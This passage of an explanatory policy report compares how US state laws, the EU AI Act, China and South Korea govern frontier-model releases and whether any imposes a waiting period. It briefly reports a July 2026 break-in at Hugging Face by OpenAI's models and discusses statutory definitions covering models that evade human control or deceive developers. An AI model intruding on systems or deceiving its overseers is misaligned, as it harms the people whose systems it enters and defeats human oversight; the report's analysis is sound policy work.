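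Notices are harder for the public to track because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models, but not the notices or how many it has received.

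## What do California, New York and Illinois require before a release?

The three US states that regulate frontier models rely mainly on publication. A developer posts its safety policy and a report on each new model online. It sends the state only a few documents, mostly about accidents or the company's internal use of its models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

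Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market.

### Who has to publish

The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue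 above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have to notify the European Commission but would not have to report the model to any of the three states. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether the definitions are still appropriate, but it cannot change them itself.

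The reports concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

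### What California requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it weighs those safeguards before deploying the model, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The state sets no standard that these practices must meet. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said an earlier version of the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they handle such risks.

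A developer that promises in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards breaks the law if it releases the model without them. But it can change that promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It could therefore lower its standard, release the model the next day and publish the new framework and its reasons three weeks later.

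The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or test it does not count as deployment.

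Under SB 53, the developer has a duty to publish the transparency report on its website but does not have to send it to anyone. The release itself does not require the developer to notify an authority.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

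Suppose a large developer starts using a new model internally on March 1 and puts it on sale on June 15. If the company has assessed the risks from internal use, a summary might reach the Office of Emergency Services by early June. That summary would be the only document about the model that the state is sure to get before customers can use it. The transparency report is due on June 15, the release date. If the company discovers a critical safety incident on June 20, it has until July 5 to report it.

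California's penalty section, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The EU's fines for a large company can be hundreds of times higher. California's fines apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report but faces no penalty under this section if it doesn't. The section also doesn't provide for a court order to stop a release.

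### How New York and Illinois differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it |
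| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Company disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All three laws have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger and let developers publish the transparency report on the day of release. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as apparently coordinated on purpose, with Illinois adding the audit.

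New York is slightly stricter about some of the paperwork. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and a company needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-risk summaries.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's publication and framework duties. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

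The audit is yearly, so it could take place months after a release. It also measures companies against their own published standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its framework is weak.

From January 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarize the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, but it does not require them to have a framework until 2028. Until then, they will probably use the one they already have for California.

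### Registration in New York and Illinois

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a nearly identical rule, and neither imposes a waiting period.

This is a registration requirement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The Act does not require the statement to cover the model's abilities or test results, though the office may add questions to the form. The office does not approve the statement, and filing it does not start a waiting period, so a company could file and release a model on the same day. It could then release more models without filing again until the two years ran out, unless the information changed or a model changed owners.

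The penalty also fits a registration rule. After a hearing, the New York office may charge $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus any unpaid share of costs. A full year of daily charges would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

New York's office may write rules to carry out the Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as having companies submit their frameworks. It might try to require the transparency report some days before release. A developer would probably object that the power to collect documents does not include the power to delay products. It could have raised a similar objection if the US Commerce Department had tried this under the 2023 executive order.

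### How the stronger controls dropped out

In 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a tougher bill than SB 53 from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training began, and to undergo yearly outside audits from 2026.

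Its central rule barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could seek an injunction as well as money.

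Even SB 1047 would not have imposed a waiting period. The developer would have assessed the risk before release, but its statement of compliance would not have been due until 30 days after it first released or used the model. The state could have sued over a dangerous release, but it would have had no guaranteed time to read anything beforehand.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to basic functions.

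Much of Newsom's reasoning for vetoing SB 1047 would also count against SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and applies based on the developer's revenue, not where people use the model. But he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The larger change was that SB 53 requires developers to publish their own safety standards, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to meet a safety standard.

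After the veto, a working group that Newsom had convened wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The group favored more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside evaluation. That July, Wiener reworked SB 53 based on the group's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

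Lawmakers then cut much of the bill's means of verification. To meet opponents' concerns, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which companies the law covers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

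The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out this ban as a difference from Wiener's new transparency bill. New York lawmakers had already dropped a requirement for third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

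Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. They repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced it with one modeled closely on California's law. They also removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

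These bans would not have imposed a waiting period, but they would have given an authority a ground for objecting if a later law added an objection window. Under the present statutes, an official who had 30 days to review a transparency report could object that it was incomplete or misleading, or that the company was breaking its own framework, but not simply that the model was too dangerous. Those grounds would be close to the ones in securities law.

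### What the first year has shown

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force during 2026, so New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce yet. The public parts of SB 53 are easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has posted a framework and a transparency report, and can compare the two.

California exempts the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that developers file from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, and will be anonymized. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how many incidents developers reported in 2026, or whether they left any out.

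In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting the California law into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list choices that the state makes at the start of implementation, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. These needs are fairly basic for a law that had been in force for ten months. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

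Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53's incident rules did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Wiener called that a mistake.

Such a case can fall outside the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm generally must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An intrusion that hurts nobody and causes less damage than that qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

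In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On November 16, California sued the company over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. By early December, the Attorney General and a state senator had introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

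### Can publication do the work of a review?

Supporters see publication as a way to make companies keep promises that used to be voluntary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to hold companies publicly accountable for commitments they have made over the years, and to gather the information that later policy will need. Singer and colleagues similarly argue that a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step, because legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait.

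These duties put real but modest pressure on developers. A developer that has to publish its test results knows that rivals, journalists and customers may read them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and staff who assess those risks are legally protected from retaliation if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General. None of these duties makes a developer wait for the government before a release. Other legislatures seem to find the approach attractive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well.

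Critics reply that publishing a plan doesn't show that the plan works. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

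The same group's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written in 2026 after Illinois added audits, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If so, a law that mostly holds companies to their own frameworks has a weak basis.

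Nobody has to read a transparency report before the model is released, either. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the Act doesn't require it to review transparency reports. A company could lawfully release a model on the same morning it posts an accurate summary of an alarming test result, so customers could be using the model before any regulator has read the summary.

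## Is it true that no frontier AI law makes developers wait?

One hypothetical model is enough to test the claim against the 2023 US order, the EU AI Act and the three state laws. Suppose a company has revenue above $500 million, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and plans a general-purpose model that will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It settles the plan on January 8, 2027, trains the model from April 1 to July 10, and intends to release it in the US and the EU on October 1. By then the New York and Illinois acts will be in force. Suppose also that President Trump had never revoked the 2023 order and that BIS had finalized its proposed quarterly reporting rule.

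### One model and five sets of duties

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Lists the planned run in its quarterly notice to BIS | 2023 order |
| January 22 | Notifies the European Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations | AI Act |
| February 17 | Answers BIS's questions, if BIS sent them on January 18 | 2023 order |
| By April 1 | Has a disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs | New York, Illinois |
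| April 1 to July 10 | Trains the model, and files another BIS notice on April 15 | 2023 order |
| July 15 | Files its next BIS notice | 2023 order |
| July 19 | Lets staff start using the model | None |
| September 10 | Finishes its last safety tests | None sets this date |
| September 30 | Sends a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, if it reports at the end of each quarter | California, New York, Illinois |
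| October 1 | Posts a transparency report, sends a model report to the AI Office, and releases the model | State laws, EU Code |
| October 15 | Files its next BIS notice | 2023 order |
| Mid-November | Answers BIS's questions about the September tests | 2023 order |

The Commission would learn of the model 252 days before its release, and BIS would learn of it a week earlier. By comparison, the US merger agencies get 30 days' notice of a merger. Officials would know well in advance that the model was coming, but most of the evidence about its dangers would reach them on October 1 or later.

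If a rival announced a launch, nothing in these laws would prevent the developer from moving its own release up to September 13. The developer would post the transparency report and send the model report on the new date, and the states would receive the internal-use summary 17 days after the public got the model.

| | Trigger | Recipient | Timing against release | Power to object before release | If the authority stays silent |
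|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, with BIS's proposal | More than 10^26 operations | BIS | Quarterly, whatever the release date | None, though BIS could ask questions | Release may go ahead |
| AI Act and Code | Presumed above 10^25 | AI Office | Notice within two weeks of knowing; model report by release | No routine objection; an emergency order needs an apparent breach and an urgent risk | Release may go ahead |
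| California | More than 10^26 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries | Transparency report by release | None | Release may go ahead |
| New York | More than 10^26 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a statement on file beforehand | None | Release may go ahead once the statement is on file and the share paid |
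| Illinois | More than 10^26 | The public; the state emergency agency | As in New York | None | As in New York |

Among the state laws' requirements, the New York and Illinois statements come closest to imposing a wait. A new developer might be delayed a few days if New York was slow to calculate the developer's share of the costs. But under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office's only job after a developer files is to add it to a public list.

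### What a compute threshold misses

A second model, from the same developer and on the same dates, takes 5 × 10^25 operations. That is still five times the EU threshold, so the European duties still apply, but none of the American ones do. Under American law, the developer doesn't have to notify BIS about this model, give the states a transparency report or internal-use summaries, file a disclosure statement before deploying it, or report an accident it causes. The Illinois General Assembly only encourages reports about models below its threshold.

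Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Because the laws share a threshold, none of them covers a model below it. If the developer also kept such a model out of the EU, it would not have to give any of these governments a document about the model.

This matters because some models of this size are at or near the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes later rounds of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. So Anthropic did not get under the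 threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows a model's first training on text and that the state laws also count.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guessed that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If he is right, the state laws still cover Anthropic's largest models. Outsiders can't easily check, because each developer calculates its own training compute and doesn't have to tell a state that a model fell below the threshold.

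Nesov also estimated that training improvements in 2026 gave developers about three times as much from each operation. With a gain of that size, the developer could build an equally capable version of the first invented model with

2 × 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 operations.

It would be just as dangerous, but the American duties would no longer apply. Kaplan expects this to continue. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

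That research still depends heavily on compute, which developers use for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. The state definitions don't mention experiments or synthetic data, but the AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher compute total under the AI Act than under California's law.

Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, as 机器之心 also reported. That threshold would bring both hypothetical models under the state laws, at least for a while. Three successive improvements of the size Nesov estimated would cut the first model's training to about 7.4 × 10^24 operations, below even the lower threshold.

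A waiting period would give developers more reason to train just below the compute threshold. Today a developer that stays under 10^26 operations avoids some paperwork, which is hardly worth redesigning a model for. If crossing the threshold also meant a month's delay while rivals were releasing models, stopping a run at 9.9 × 10^25 would be much more attractive.

One possible replacement is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it to set common limits. Kaplan objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, and the figures that 机器之心 reproduced from the two companies support him:

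| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit set between those two losses would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. Developers can also make loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for it. To get a worse score on an index of abilities, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

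The drawback of using a capability test as a trigger is that nobody can run it until there is a model to test. This is acceptable for a waiting period before release, because the model exists by then. A law could keep compute as the trigger for the early notice and use test results to decide which releases have to wait. Kaplan wants developers to track several measures together, including loss, abilities after training, and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

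### China's filing before a public launch

In China, a chatbot developer often does have to wait, and the rules have no compute threshold. The main rules, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on August 15, 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* gives internet forums, blogs and chat rooms as likely examples, and a general-purpose chatbot used by millions of people easily fits the category.

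Article 17 doesn't set out a procedure. It refers to older rules, and these don't read like a licence:

- The 2018 security assessment rules have the provider assess itself or hire someone to do it, and submit the report before launch. Officials review the report and can order the provider to do the assessment again.
- The 2022 algorithm rules have the provider file within ten working days *after* it starts the service. The regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete filing, or to explain why it won't register an incomplete one.

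Read literally, this means a report before launch and a notice after it. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have expressly required providers to apply for the assessment before offering a service to the public, but the final Article 17 left out the word "before".

In practice the change seems to have made little difference. neo_english (2023), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost days after the final version appeared, still read the assessment and filing as preconditions for launch. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on August 31, 2023, after the government cleared it, and regulators have since published lists of the services they have registered. For a public chatbot in mainland China, the system works much more like a licence than an objection window, so a company that hears nothing can't safely assume it may launch.

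The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a Chinese developer could train the first invented model, put its own staff to work on it and sell access abroad without filing under them. Whether a model needs clearance also depends on its influence on the public, so a small chatbot may need it while a far more capable model used only inside a company doesn't.

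### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the American laws. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act applies extra safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists these duties as a risk management plan, measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and reporting on how the operator carried them out.

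The first hypothetical model would meet that threshold and the second would not. However, Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft of the rules that could also cover systems the government designates as high-risk. The US trade agency advises companies to check their compliance before they launch in Korea, but the Act does not make them wait for the ministry to read a report.

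The duties have had little force so far. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the 10^26 standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily.

### How far the claim holds

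The claim is true of laws aimed at frontier models, but not of all AI rules, because China in practice holds back public chatbots until regulators have registered them. As of early December 2026, the AI Act, the California, New York and Illinois statutes and South Korea's Act do not require a developer to hold a model for a fixed time after giving notice, and neither did the 2023 order. The Commission can block a particular model in an emergency, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois will require a company to have its paperwork on file first, but a developer that has met its duties can release on the day it chooses. The state laws usually don't require even a report on a model below 10^26 operations.

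The same is true of the earlier stages, from training to use inside the company. That gap is becoming more important because developers now have models well ahead of the ones they sell. On Anthropic's capability index, the best publicly released Claude model scored 179.4 in November 2026, while an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were already using scored 186.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that developers hold a newly trained model back from AI research for some days while they test it, but no frontier AI law requires them to do so.

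## Why does the EU act after a model is on the market?

The AI Act follows EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The maker checks a product before selling it, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. They can order a dangerous toy off the shelves, but they don't approve toys in advance. When legislators added general-purpose models to the Act in 2023, they kept the monitoring by authorities but left out the formal check before sale.

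### The product-safety model

EU product laws set out what a product must achieve, and European standards bodies write technical standards that explain how. If a manufacturer follows the standard, authorities presume that its product complies. The manufacturer usually assesses compliance itself. For some riskier products, it must hire an independent assessor, called a notified body, and may not sell without that body's certificate.

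The European Commission applied this pattern to AI in its April 2021 proposal. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* explains that a system counts as "high-risk" because of its intended purpose. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that already need outside assessment. Others are stand-alone systems on a list, such as software for ranking job applicants.

The company selling that software would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Once it had checked its own compliance and registered the system in an EU database, it could start selling the same day, without an official reading the documentation first. The main exception among stand-alone systems was remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, which needed an outside assessor.

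The Commission said it relied on self-assessment because AI was changing quickly and people were only beginning to learn how to audit it. Notified bodies also needed time to build capacity. In the public consultation, more than half of those who commented on enforcement wanted companies to assess their own risks before sale and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards. Business associations especially favoured this approach.

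While preparing the proposal, the Commission sketched something like an objection window for facial recognition in public places. An organization that wanted to use the technology would have sent an assessment to a data protection authority, which could have objected within a set period. The Commission chose another approach, but the idea was familiar in Brussels before work began there on rules for frontier models.

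### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Its risk classes depended on intended purpose, but a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions has no single purpose. That November, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) proposed that releasing a general-purpose system should not by itself bring it under the Act. The duties would fall on whoever put the system to a regulated use.

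OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, and Parliament took the opposite approach. It adopted its negotiating position on June 14, 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the legal blog GALA (2023). The text covered "foundation models", which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes as models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes that a new Article 28b put duties on the developers of these models but not on their users.

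Article 28b would have required developers to comply with its duties before putting a model on the market. The law firm Fieldfisher called these duties extremely far-reaching in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, and thought that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately. But developers would have judged their own compliance, without having to wait for an authority to agree.

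Parliament then had to negotiate with the Council, where Spain held the presidency. Spain supported a tiered approach, with stricter rules for more powerful models, and made some early progress. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both building powerful models. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three countries' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies and warned that it could jeopardize the whole Act.

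In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for both large and small developers, Reuters (2023) reported. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), so "mandatory" overstated how binding the codes would initially be. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works and what it can do.

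The paper argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted in TechInformed). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments also didn't want to introduce untested rules. Both arguments applied to any binding duty on a model, before or after its release.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) sets binding duties and fines for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. It also includes codes of practice as a way to show compliance with the law, not as a substitute for it.

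| Text | Duties for general-purpose models | What had to happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None of their own | Nothing |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Article 28b, for every foundation model | The developer had to comply, by its own assessment |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Codes of conduct and model cards | Nothing enforceable at first |
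| Final Act, agreed December 2023 | Documentation for all; notice, testing and risk mitigation for the most capable | A notice, if the developer already knew the model would qualify |

### Did anyone propose approval before release?

None of these four texts would have made a developer wait for an authority's approval. Members of Parliament tabled thousands of amendments, and one may have included such a requirement, but it did not become the position of Parliament, the Council or the Commission. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models in general and would surely have opposed an approval requirement too, but no institution had proposed one.

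There is no official explanation of why the EU rejected a waiting period for models. The Commission explained why it preferred self-assessment for high-risk systems, and the three governments explained why they wanted codes. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, adds a reason specific to models, which is that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it is on the market or once other companies start working with it.

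The most likely explanation, though this is inference, is that legislators started with a product-safety law, added models to it late, and spent the last weeks arguing over whether binding duties should apply to models at all. A waiting period would have been an extreme position in that argument.

### How good are the reasons for acting afterwards?

The strongest design reason is that **a general-purpose model has no single use to certify**. An assessor can test whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, but can't test everything people might do with a chatbot. A waiting period wouldn't require testing every use, though, because the authority could check only for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to later enforcement. The Act already takes this approach when it identifies models with systemic risk by their capabilities rather than their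 purpose.

**Standards did not exist** in 2023, and delays in producing them are still a problem. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons the high-risk rules are harder to comply with than expected. Without a standard, a developer can't know in advance what will pass.

The Code of Practice fills part of the gap for models. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Act's text, it does so only until a harmonized standard appears. When a developer doesn't sign the Code, the Commission already has to judge its safety work without a standard, but it does so after release. A vague test would cause more problems before release, because each mistaken objection would delay a product, so the law would need to state the grounds for objecting quite precisely.

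Developers also update models after release, and users find abilities that the developer missed. A waiting period that restarted with every update would be unworkable for a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks.

Under the 2021 proposal, which followed the product-safety model, a high-risk system needed a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and changes that the provider had planned and documented in advance didn't count. A similar rule could exempt routine updates to a model. Abilities that turn up after release are a good reason to keep powers to act then, but a check before release is still useful because, if a developer publishes a model's weights, a later recall can't retrieve the copies.

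Finally, **the Commission had no body that could test models**. The 2021 proposal left most enforcement to the member states and estimated that each would need between one and 25 full-time staff. In 2023, before the Commission had set up the AI Office, the lack of a testing body was a fair objection to checking models before release. Even after the office was set up, the Omnibus urged the Commission to give it enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, which suggests that legislators weren't confident it had them.

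These reasons justify a narrow review that lets the model be released if the office runs out of time. They are much better arguments against certifying models as safe than against an objection window, which doesn't require certification.

### EU merger law already makes companies wait

Since 1990, the EU has barred large companies from completing a merger while the European Commission reviews it. The current rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004). They were still a "mandatory and suspensory regime" in 2026, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026).

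The main test covers deals between companies with combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, if at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. The review then works like this:

1. The companies notify the Commission after they agree on the deal and before they carry it out.
2. The Commission has 25 working days to clear the deal or open an in-depth investigation. The count starts on the working day after it receives complete information. It gets 35 days if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case.
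3. If it has "serious doubts", it has another 90 working days. Concessions can extend this to 105, and the companies can agree to up to 20 more.
4. If the Commission misses a deadline, the law treats the deal as cleared.

With every extension, the wait lasts 160 working days, or about 32 weeks. The count can also stop if the companies withhold information and the Commission has to demand it by formal decision. The companies can ask for an exemption if the wait would do serious harm.

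This is an objection window, and it is stronger than the American one in one respect, because the Commission can prohibit a deal itself without going to court first. It can also order companies that have already merged to separate. An AI law could copy the power to prohibit easily enough, but it could not copy the power to reverse once a model's weights are public.

The merger timetable would be rather slow for AI. The hypothetical developer in the previous section finished its safety tests on Friday, September 10, 2027 and planned to release its model on October 1. If it sent a complete file that Friday, the 25 working days would run from September 13 to October 15, delaying the release by about two weeks. An in-depth investigation could hold the model until around the end of February 2028, by which time the developer might well have a better model ready.

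### Who could add a standstill to the AI Act?

In Europe, a waiting period like this one is called a standstill. The Commission could not on its own create one for AI models. Its delegated acts under *Article 51, EU AI Act* can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators. Those changes could bring more models into the systemic-risk class, but they would not delay any model's release.

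The EU treaties also reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. A ban on selling a product for several weeks would almost certainly be one of them, so delegating broader powers to the Commission wouldn't help much. The Commission couldn't impose a waiting period through the Code of Practice either, because developers can decline to sign it.

A member state probably couldn't impose a waiting period on its own either. The Act is designed to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the Act expressly allows them, and the Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models.

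Parliament and the Council could do it by amending the Act, though they would need a proposal from the Commission first. The amendment would have to do at least five things:

- require the full model report, which the Code now makes due at release, some weeks earlier
- bar the developer from placing the model on the market during that time
- list the grounds on which the AI Office may object
- let the release go ahead if the office stays silent
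- extend the fines to developers that release early.

If legislators also wanted to require a waiting period before internal use, they would have to narrow the Act's exclusion for research and testing done before a model is on the market.

The Omnibus shows that amendments can pass quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed it the following July. Among other things, it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, so legislators were willing to keep some AI products off the market even in a law meant to reduce burdens.

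#### Would the amendment survive in court?

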